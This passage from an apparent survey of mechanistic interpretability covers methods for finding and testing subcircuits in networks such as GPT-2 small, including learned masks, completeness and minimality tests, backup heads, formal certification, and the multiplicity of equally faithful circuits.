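A third approach is to train the selection of edges. In Hanna and colleagues' formula for running a subcircuit, each edge has a switch that is 1 if the edge is kept and 0 if it isn't. This approach replaces the switch with a continuous value $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so an edge can carry a mixture of its own signal and the stand-in. The loss then changes smoothly with every $\alpha$, so gradient descent can adjust all the edges together to lower both the loss and the number of edges.

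The training can settle on $\alpha$ values such as 0.5, which keep half of an edge's signal and don't define a subcircuit. Li and Janson avoid this by training a probability $\theta$ that each edge belongs in the subcircuit. On each training input, an edge's $\alpha$ is usually exactly 0 or 1. With probability $\theta(1-\theta)$, it is a random value in between, which the method uses to measure the gradient. This happens a quarter of the time for an edge with $\theta = 0.5$ but rarely for an edge with $\theta$ close to 0 or 1, so the method mostly measures the gradient for undecided edges.

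On the indirect object task, the method found a subcircuit with 385 edges, about 1.2% of the total, and a KL divergence of 0.220. ACDC's smallest subcircuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges. Edge Pruning (2024) also learns masks over edges. Barez and colleagues report that methods that learn masks usually find smaller subcircuits than patching or gradient scores do, but that their results depend partly on chance and on settings such as the learning rate.

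DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term is low when the subcircuit gives the same answer as the whole network. The second is low when the discarded part can't do the task on its own. The third penalizes the weights and edges that remain.

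On the indirect object task, DiscoGP kept 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges, and the resulting circuit predicted the right name in every test sentence. Masking only the weights kept 1.87% of them and gave 98.4% accuracy, but it removed no edges, so the graph became no simpler.

ACDC kept 2.45% of the edges in the same comparison and scored 51.6%, about the same as guessing. This is weak evidence about which search is better, because Yu and colleagues tested every subcircuit with zeros in place of the discarded part, while ACDC had chosen its edges using signals from other prompts instead of zeros.

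They defend using zeros by arguing that patching removes almost nothing. The signals on an edge for the original and altered indirect object prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But if most of a signal is the same for every sentence, changing the name will barely alter its direction, even when the small remainder determines which name later heads select.

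Learning a mask may also build a new solution instead of finding the network's own. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights outside its word vectors, so DiscoGP can choose among an enormous number of modified networks. Conmy and colleagues saw signs of this problem in a much less flexible method, which learns masks over whole components. It could lower its loss even on networks whose weights they had reset, especially when the removed components' outputs were replaced with zeros. They conclude that this method is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. Pruning weights also changes what a kept head computes, so an experiment on the pruned head may not predict what the original would do.

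### Comparing searches across sizes

One way to compare searches is to count how many edges of a subcircuit found by hand each one recovers, and how many other edges it includes, as the size of its subcircuit varies. Researchers often summarise this as an area under a curve, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for guessing. On the indirect object task, Conmy and colleagues measured an area of 0.869 for ACDC with KL divergence, but 0.589 with the logit difference. On Greater-Than, they measured 0.853 with KL divergence, but 0.461 with the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. With these task-specific metrics, a simpler method that scores components by their gradients did better than ACDC on both tasks.

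These comparisons assume that the manual subcircuit is correct. Conmy and colleagues warn that such subcircuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Hanna and colleagues found that a subcircuit can overlap heavily with the manual one and still be unfaithful.

The alternative is to compare loss or faithfulness at equal sizes with the same stand-in. Li and Janson did this for the indirect object and Greater-Than tasks with four kinds of stand-in. Their learned masks had the lowest loss at every size in every case, but the comparison covers only two tasks and one network. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) extends this kind of test. Barez and colleagues describe it as providing standard tasks and combining faithfulness scores across tasks and settings.

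The area under the faithfulness curve summarises it in one number, but this number is larger for subcircuits that overshoot the network. A search whose subcircuits score 1.3 at every size would rank above one whose subcircuits score a perfect 1.0. The area between the curve and 1, where smaller is better, would reverse that ranking, so it is the better choice for someone who wants to predict the network. Geng and colleagues showed that a faithfulness score can still misrank subcircuits of the same size, and any search that optimises the score can make the same error.

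### Networks and graphs that leave less out

Another way to get smaller subcircuits is to change how the network is trained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses transformers with most of their weights held at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and the search for a subcircuit starts with fewer edges. But the resulting subcircuit explains a specially trained network, and its predictions may not carry over to an ordinary one.

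Attribution graphs replace the least readable parts of an existing model with something easier to read. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer (2025), a method from the AI company Anthropic that replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is a separately trained model that represents the input to an MLP layer with a small number of active features, each of which can add to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. These features are the main nodes of the graph, and people can describe many of them in words.

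The method builds a graph for one prompt at a time. The strength of the edge from a feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to a feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} z_s\; v_{\text{in},t}^\top\, J_\ell\; v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$$

Here $z_s$ is the first feature's activation, and $v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$ is the direction the first feature adds to layer $\ell$'s output. $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and attention heads carry that contribution to the second feature, and $v_{\text{in},t}$ is the direction the second feature responds to. The sum covers every layer the first feature writes to before the second one reads. Unlike an EAP score, this needs no altered prompt.

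The transcoder only approximates the MLP layers. Researchers can add the difference between the real output and the transcoder's output to the graph as an "error node". An error node affects later nodes, but nothing in the graph explains how its value arose. If much of the answer depends on error nodes, readers can see that the graph leaves much of the calculation unexplained.

Barez and colleagues give a general measure of how much such a reconstruction misses:

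$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the real signal, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ its average over the inputs. A value of 0.1 means that the reconstruction misses a tenth of the signal's variation. That tenth might still contain the information that decides the answer, so they also recommend running the network with the reconstructed signals and measuring how much of its performance survives.

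Even when the features are readable, the full graph can have too many nodes and edges to follow, so researchers must prune or group them. They therefore face the same tradeoff between size and fidelity with features as they do with heads.

Circuit Tracer also keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. The graph can show what information moved through a head, but not why the head attended where it did. In the indirect object task, the graph would not explain how the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from John, even though this step largely determines which name GPT-2 small predicts.

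## Testing a subcircuit for missing and surplus parts

A subcircuit can match the network's output closely and still lack parts that the network uses. It can also contain parts that make no difference. A faithfulness score can miss both problems because it compares the subcircuit with the network in only one condition, where stand-ins replace all the discarded parts and every kept part works normally.

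### Two paths, either of which is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the simplest case. The input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Two nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is $Y = A \lor B$, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network therefore always outputs $X$, and removing either node would not change that.

A subcircuit can keep neither node, only $A$, only $B$, or both. Discarded nodes are set to 0. The subcircuit that keeps neither gives the wrong output whenever $X = 1$, so its error is $p$. The other three always match the network's output, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them.

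Asking for the smallest faithful subcircuit makes things worse, because it eliminates $\{A, B\}$, the only one that contains everything the network uses, and leaves a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

Interventions on single nodes do settle the question. If a subcircuit has discarded a node, setting that node has no effect on its output:

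| Intervention | Network | Keeping $A$ | Keeping $B$ | Keeping both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $A$ to 0 | $X$ | 0 | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 | $X$ |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 1 |

Only the subcircuit with both nodes matches the network in every row. Testing more interventions can rule out subcircuits that matched exactly before, but it can't add new matches. Choosing the interventions is hard in a large network, where a second path may operate on only some inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right ones as an open problem.

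### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used a similar OR example to motivate two criteria beyond faithfulness. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, and let $C \setminus K$ be the subcircuit with a set of heads $K$ also ablated. A subcircuit is complete if the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every $K \subseteq C$. When $K$ is empty, this is the ordinary faithfulness gap. In the OR example, $\{A\}$ fails when $K = \{A\}$, because the subcircuit has nothing left while the network still has $B$.

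A subcircuit is minimal if, for every head $v$ in it, there is some set $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. Removing $A$ from $\{A, B\}$ changes nothing by itself, but it changes the output once $B$ has gone.

The 26 heads of the indirect object subcircuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a few. They tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets they built greedily, adding one head at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. The random sets and the classes had small scores, but the greedy sets scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's normal logit difference. For those sets, the subcircuit is nearly useless for predicting how the network behaves without the heads. The greedy sets also mix several classes (one contains two name movers,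 two induction heads and a previous token head), so it is hard to tell from them what the subcircuit lacks.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler subcircuit with 13 of the 26 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. Its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full subcircuit. It is better on both size and faithfulness, but it is incomplete. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the network and the simpler subcircuit, the network did much better. A greedy search for the worst combinations to remove gave similarly large incompleteness scores for both subcircuits. The other 13 heads therefore help to predict the effect of removing a whole class, but not the effect of removing the worst combinations.

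In the minimality test, Wang and colleagues found, for every head, a set $K$ of other heads such that removing the head after $K$ changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value. The size of the change varies widely. With the other two duplicate token heads removed, removing head 0.1 lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a change of 37% of the normal value. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely pass. Removing either one lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after most of the circuit's output heads have been removed.

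The minimality criterion is lenient because each head needs only one favourable $K$, and the researcher can search for it. It also counts changes in either direction. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and the criterion treats this increase as a reason to keep 9.6.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once. This should have destroyed the behaviour if these were the only heads that copied Mary's name to the output, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

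They repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated and found that other heads now had large direct effects on the logits. They kept the eight heads with an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to John.

Some of the recovery comes from the two negative heads, which have less to suppress when the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to these negative heads. The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to Mary. Without that output, the backup heads attend more to Mary and raise the logit for that name.

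Wang and colleagues suggested that this compensation comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it learns to work without them. Dropout isn't needed to explain the negative heads' share, which follows automatically from the fact that they normally suppress copied words.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of general training text. It compared the change in the logits after removing a head with the direct contribution that head had made to them. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in models of other sizes and families. The repair was usually imperfect, so removing a head still had a small effect.

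Predictions of an edit's effect can therefore be wrong in two opposite directions. A head's normal contribution to the logits can greatly overstate the effect of removing it, because other heads compensate. But adding up the effects of removing heads one at a time can understate the effect of removing them together. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added up.

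Backups are hard to find because they may do nothing in a normal run. Suppose $A$ copies the input, $B$ outputs 1 only if the input is 1 and $A$ is 0, and $N$ always outputs 0. The network outputs $A + B + N$. In a normal run, $B$ and $N$ both output 0, removing either one changes nothing, and the output is equally sensitive to both. But if someone removes $A$, $B$ copies the input instead, while $N$ still outputs 0. A score based only on a part's normal activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone must therefore be the same for $B$ and $N$. Gong and colleagues prove that such cases exist. The gradient scores that many searches use to choose edges have this limitation.

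Their remedy is to measure each head's effect twice, before and after removing a set $S$ of known heads:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits when head $u$ alone is missing, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the further change when $S$ is already missing. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact network gives each token and averaged over prompts. A head scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions and above zero if it matters more when $S$ is missing. Each head needs only two extra measurements, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of heads.

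With the three name movers as $S$, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score that used only the intact network. To test whether any damage of similar size would work as well, Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads, matched for their effect on the network. The figure then fell to about 40%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

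Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by measuring their effect after removing the name movers, so a method that measures heads in the same condition has an advantage in finding them. A better test is whether the new heads improve an incomplete subcircuit. Adding them cut Gong and colleagues' measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the incompleteness remained. On eight other models, the heads the method chose also did better than the same number of random heads. But the method can only find backups for a set of heads that someone has already identified.

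### Comparing a subcircuit with chance

We can't easily judge whether a 1% effect is large without knowing how large an effect an irrelevant head would have. Shi and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' criteria lack this reference point, and propose hypothesis tests instead. Each test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be very unlikely were it true. In their three strictest tests, the null hypothesis is that the subcircuit is ideal.

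The equivalence test compares the subcircuit's task score with the whole network's on each prompt. The null hypothesis is that the subcircuit scores higher on about half of the prompts, which in the experiments means between 40% and 60%.

The independence test runs the discarded part without the subcircuit. The null hypothesis is that the discarded part's scores are statistically independent of the full network's. If they aren't, the discarded part still contains information relevant to the task.

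The minimality test removes one edge from the subcircuit and measures the average change in its score. For comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the subcircuit and then remove one of the new edges, which they assume to be irrelevant. The null hypothesis is that the original edge matters more than 90% of these random edges do. Rejecting it for even one edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested, means the subcircuit has a surplus edge.

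A subcircuit passes a test if the null hypothesis survives:

| Subcircuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | small, trained | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | small, trained | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
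| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Passing a test is weak evidence, because a test can also fail to reject the null hypothesis when there are too few prompts to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real differences.

The equivalence test detects consistent bias but not large errors that balance out. A subcircuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 too low fails the test, although it predicts the network almost perfectly. A subcircuit whose logit difference is 3 too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes.

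Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect object subcircuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than subcircuit, without making either less faithful, so neither is minimal. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters, because a head can matter even if some of its edges don't. Shi and colleagues also remove each edge while the rest of the subcircuit is intact, so the edge from $A$ in the OR example would count as surplus because $B$ still works. Some of the edges they removed may therefore be backups, which a person would need in order to predict the effect of an edit.

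In a less strict test, Shi and colleagues compared each subcircuit's faithfulness with that of random subcircuits of various sizes. The indirect object and Greater-Than subcircuits were significantly more faithful than random ones containing 90% of the network's edges. But a random subcircuit of that size will usually lack something important. If a task needed just 50 particular edges, a random 90% of all edges would include all of them only about once in 200 draws. (Shi and colleagues drew whole paths rather than single edges, so the exact odds differ.) The result may therefore partly reflect how much removing random edges harms the network's performance.

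Shi and colleagues also tested whether removing the subcircuit damages the network. In all four trained examples, it did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the network. However, when the replacement values came from altered prompts, removing the indirect object or Greater-Than subcircuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This didn't happen when the replacement values were zeros. They conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a subcircuit.

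Comparing a subcircuit with random edges from the same trained network tests the researcher's choice of edges, but not whether the search would have found an impressive subcircuit in any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing this by repeating the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. The title refers to a similar control from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis methods found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

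Suppose a search finds a subcircuit with score $T_{\text{obs}}$ in the trained network, and scores $T_1, \ldots, T_B$ in $B$ random ones. The estimated p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The random networks don't need training, so most of the computation goes into repeating the search.

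The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal signals. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the model.

Applying the same control to subcircuits requires a carefully chosen score. A random network gives Mary and John nearly equal probabilities, so a rescaled faithfulness score would divide by a number close to zero. With KL divergence, almost any subcircuit of a random network would match the full network well, because changing the names probably barely affects the output. Even a good subcircuit of GPT-2 small could look poor by comparison. A fairer score would also measure how much the network's output depends on the names.

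The paper calls this control a low bar, even with a suitable score. The control can catch a search that finds structure everywhere, but not a subcircuit that is missing one of two real paths. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a software library that reports six diagnostics and matched baselines because no single score covers every kind of error.

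### Proofs over whole regions of inputs

All of these tests use samples, so a subcircuit could pass and still fail on an input nobody tried. The methods in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead prove that a subcircuit's output stays close to the network's throughout a continuous region, such as all images whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given image.

The paper defines two guarantees. Let $f_G$ be the network's output and $f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha)$ the subcircuit's output when the discarded part has the values $\alpha$. A subcircuit is input-robust if, for fixed stand-ins $\alpha$,

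$$\|f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region } \mathcal{Z}$$

It is patching-robust if, for each of a given set of inputs $x$,

$$\|f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$ is the set of signals that the discarded part can produce over the region.

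Either guarantee provides the bound required for the toy network's margin argument. If no logit changes by more than $\delta$, the difference between two logits changes by at most $2\delta$. So wherever the subcircuit's logit for one answer exceeds all the others by more than $2\delta$, the network gives that answer too.

To prove input robustness, the researchers join the network and the subcircuit into one larger network with a shared input, then run a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on the difference between the two outputs over the whole region. These bounds may be loose, so the verifier can fail to certify a good subcircuit. The search is greedy, like ACDC, but it removes a part only if the verifier can certify what remains.

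The researchers tested this on small image networks that recognise handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, and on TaxiNet, a dataset for guiding aircraft on the ground. Every subcircuit from the certified search was robust by construction. When an ordinary search checked faithfulness only on sampled inputs, 9.5% to 46.5% of its subcircuits were input-robust, depending on the dataset. Of the subcircuits found by patching with zeros or means, 33.3% to 63.3% were patching-robust. The certified subcircuits were about the same size or slightly larger. In TaxiNet, for example, requiring input robustness raised the average size from 5.8 parts to 6.8.

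The main drawback of the certified searches is that they are slow. They took from three to about 50 minutes for input robustness and up to 90 minutes for patching robustness, while the ordinary searches took less than a second on average. Verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, and the experiments don't include a language model.

Small continuous changes are also less natural for text than for images, because replacing one name with another is a discrete change. For the indirect object task, exhaustive testing may be more practical than a proof. Wang and colleagues' templates use 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects, which gives at most about 120 million sentences. A modern graphics processor could run GPT-2 small on all of them. Testing every sentence with a fixed set of stand-ins would show exactly where the subcircuit and the network disagree, but only for those sentences.

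The certified search also has to deal with surplus parts. Suppose a network has six nodes and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first node copies $x_2$, the next two copy $x_1$, and the other three cancel each other out. The first three nodes give the right output, $x_2$, because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one of these three nodes breaks the subcircuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ does not. A search that removes only one node at a time would stop at three nodes, even though the first node alone is enough.

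The greedy search avoids this trap if adding parts to a faithful subcircuit can never make it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness doesn't guarantee this. With a tolerance of 0.2, the 13-head indirect object subcircuit is faithful, with a gap of 0.1, but the 26-head subcircuit that contains it is not. The paper proves that requiring both kinds of robustness does guarantee it, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that any mixture of reachable signals is itself reachable. Even then, the search only finds a subcircuit from which nothing more can be removed, and a completely different one might be smaller.

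Patching robustness can detect a missing path when ordinary faithfulness does not. In the OR example, $B$ takes both values as the input varies. If the input is 0 and the stand-in for $B$ is 1, the subcircuit that keeps only $A$ outputs 1 instead of 0, so it fails. But patching robustness can't detect that a dormant backup is missing if the backup is always 0 in normal runs, because 0 is then the only stand-in the guarantee has to cover. A subcircuit without that backup can have a perfect certificate and still predict the wrong output when someone removes $A$.

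## When different subcircuits pass the same tests

Two subcircuits can pass the same tests while sharing hardly any edges. If both predict the network's answers, someone who only wants those answers can use either. But the two explain those answers by different parts of the network, so they may give different predictions of what happens when someone changes one of those parts.

### Counting every candidate in a small network

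GPT-2 small has far too many subcircuits to list, but it is possible to list them all in a network with a handful of neurons. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for small networks trained on Boolean functions. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each of its subcircuits with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

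Next, they tried to read each of the 85 subcircuits as a set of logic gates. An interpretation assigns a gate such as AND or OR to every neuron, and it is valid if the neuron's activation always reveals that gate's output. Each subcircuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, not counting those that differ only by swapping 0 and 1. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

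XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a subcircuit can pass by getting four yes-or-no answers right. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted subcircuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the search skipped subcircuits that kept most of the network. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

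Choosing the smallest candidate didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. As a pragmatic alternative, they discuss accepting several explanations as long as each one supports the predictions or control that people want. This fits Jenner's view of subcircuits as abstractions, but it helps only if the candidates agree on those predictions.

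### Subcircuits of GPT-2 small with little in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for rivals in GPT-2 small on purpose. It uses DiscoGP to learn which edges to keep, then runs the search again with an added penalty for reusing edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

$R$ is the set of edges in the earlier subcircuit, $|E|$ is the number of edges in the network, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that the new search keeps edge $e$. On the indirect object task, this gave two subcircuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With everything else set to zero, both scored the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either one. The paper calls this close to chance. The overlap is very small, but it is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share.

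After 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges were in every subcircuit, out of 7,382 that were in at least one. The paper takes this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core, but an intersection can only shrink as sets are added, and 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly share no edges. The 11 edges alone are also enough to choose the right name more than 90% of the time, which suggests that they are a common core.

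The researchers then cut the 11 edges down to three that still get 86.7% of the answers right. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7, then to the logits. This is odd because head 10.7, a negative name mover, normally lowers Mary's logit. A likely explanation is that zeros have replaced the head's queries and keys, so it attends equally to every position. It would then lower the logits of both names, but John's more, because John appears twice. If so, this subcircuit gets the right answer by counting mentions, unlike the name movers.

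No subcircuit found without these three edges got more than 80% of the answers right on the full task. When the researchers searched separately on sentences with Mary first and sentences with John first, they found good subcircuits that lack all three edges, and they conclude that no component is indispensable. However, these subcircuits may be solving an easier task. If the order never changes, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a subcircuit can succeed without detecting that a name is repeated.

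Subcircuits that have to pass a stricter test tend to overlap more. The researchers compared two training objectives using a different search method, Edge Pruning. When the objective only rewarded the right name, the least similar pair of subcircuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it required the subcircuit to match the network's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34.0%. The second set of subcircuits was larger, with 499 edges on average instead of 320, but size alone can't explain the change, since random sets of 499 edges would overlap by less than 1%.

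### Why rivals are common

The paper's theoretical explanation treats the network's output as a sum. If each edge's effect is roughly linear, the logits of a subcircuit $C$ on a prompt $x$ are

$$z_C(x) \approx z_0(x) + \sum_{e \in C} J_e(x)$$

where $z_0$ is the output of a reference run and $J_e$ is the contribution of edge $e$. A network has so many subsets of edges that some very different subsets should have nearly the same total. As in the toy network, a large enough margin protects the answer from small changes, so near misses become exact agreement on the answer.

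If a test uses few enough prompts, some different subcircuits must get nearly the same results on it. Suppose 40 edges each add between 0 and 1 to the logit difference on a prompt. These edges have about 1.1 trillion subsets, and each subset's total lies between 0 and 40. If we divide that range into 40,000 steps of 0.001, at least one step must contain more than 27 million subsets. Each further prompt multiplies the number of possible combinations of steps by 40,000. With three prompts, there are more combinations than subsets, so counting no longer guarantees that two subsets share one. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the same guarantee lasts until about 1,300 prompts.

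Neither this count nor the paper's theorem shows that the matching subsets have few edges in common, or that either of them matches the network. The theorem assumes that two sets of edges with low overlap and matching contributions exist, and proves that both then preserve the network's answers. It explains why margins allow different subcircuits to preserve the same answers, but the evidence that GPT-2 small has such subcircuits comes from the experiments.

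### Different analysts, different subcircuits

Researchers can also end up with different subcircuits without trying to. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks what would happen if two competent analysts studied the same network with the same software but different reasonable settings. Mahale is concerned with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. He varied seven choices for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small: the search objective, the type of stand-in, the altered prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a subcircuit.

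A fixed rule then turned each subcircuit into a short statement about which layers matter most (early, middle or late) and how large the subcircuit is. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", covered 41.1% of the subcircuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", covered 28.5%.

Much of the contradiction Mahale sees between these two statements comes from the subcircuits' sizes. About 74% of the sparse subcircuits point to late layers, while about 84% of the distributed ones point to early layers. A search that keeps few edges may stop near the output, while one that keeps thousands also includes what feeds those edges. Comparing only subcircuits of equal size, and only by the layers they point to, reduces the disagreement to 27.1%. For random subcircuits of the same sizes it is 38.2%, so the searches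 do find something stable, but two analysts would still often name different layers.

Some of this variation comes from imprecise searches. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, repeated the search on four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool. EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, often chose different edges for each sample. It multiplies a signal's total change by the average gradient between the altered and original prompts, even if most of the change happens at one point along the way. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how much the signal $a$ changes in that step:

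$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Here $M$ is the task metric, $K$ is the number of steps, and $x^k$ is the blended input at step $k$. Suppose $a$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the first tenth of the blend and then stays there. If the metric is $a^2$, it changes by 1. With many small steps, the new score is also 1, but EAP-IG's is 1.9 because it includes the gradient of 2 from the rest of the blend, when $a$ is no longer changing. Across several models and tasks, subcircuits found with the new scores overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's did and were similarly faithful.

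Better scores don't remove all the variation, because the network seems to use different parts for different sentence templates. When Wu and colleagues found a separate subcircuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between subcircuits in the same group and almost none between groups. Subcircuits from different groups explain different parts of the task distribution, so they aren't competing explanations.

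### Do the different subcircuits compute the same thing?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that structural differences between subcircuits can be superficial. In its main task, the network should copy an earlier sequence, predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers searched for subcircuits separately on rarer and more common words, in five Pythia models, and repeated each search three times. On average, subcircuits from repeated searches on the same kind of word overlapped by 39–79%, depending on the model. Subcircuits for different kinds of words overlapped only slightly less, by 37–76%.

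To see whether the remaining differences matter, they started with the edges that the searches had selected for every kind of word, then added the edges selected for only one kind. This improved accuracy on the other kinds of words 81–97% as much as it did on that kind. So edges that seem specific to rare words also help with common ones. In the four larger models, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of a full subcircuit's accuracy.

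The same tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In these models, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Mahale rejects the idea that his subcircuits are interchangeable in this way. He compared which prompts each one got right, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

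$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the subcircuits' mistakes were unrelated. His subcircuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed only slightly more often than their similar accuracy rates would produce by chance.

A third of his subcircuits have just ten edges, and the smallest ones are right about 51% of the time. They hardly do the task, so it isn't surprising that their answers don't match. This weakens the comparison but doesn't explain the whole result, because kappa stays below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reaches 95%.

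*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports much higher agreement, between 78% and 93% in the four larger models, but doesn't correct these figures for chance. Two subcircuits that are each right with probability $a$ and make unrelated mistakes will agree on a share

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

of prompts. The average accuracy of the subcircuits in these models was between 88% and 96%, which gives an expected agreement of 79–92%. The reported agreement is hardly any higher, so it doesn't show that the subcircuits fail on the same prompts.

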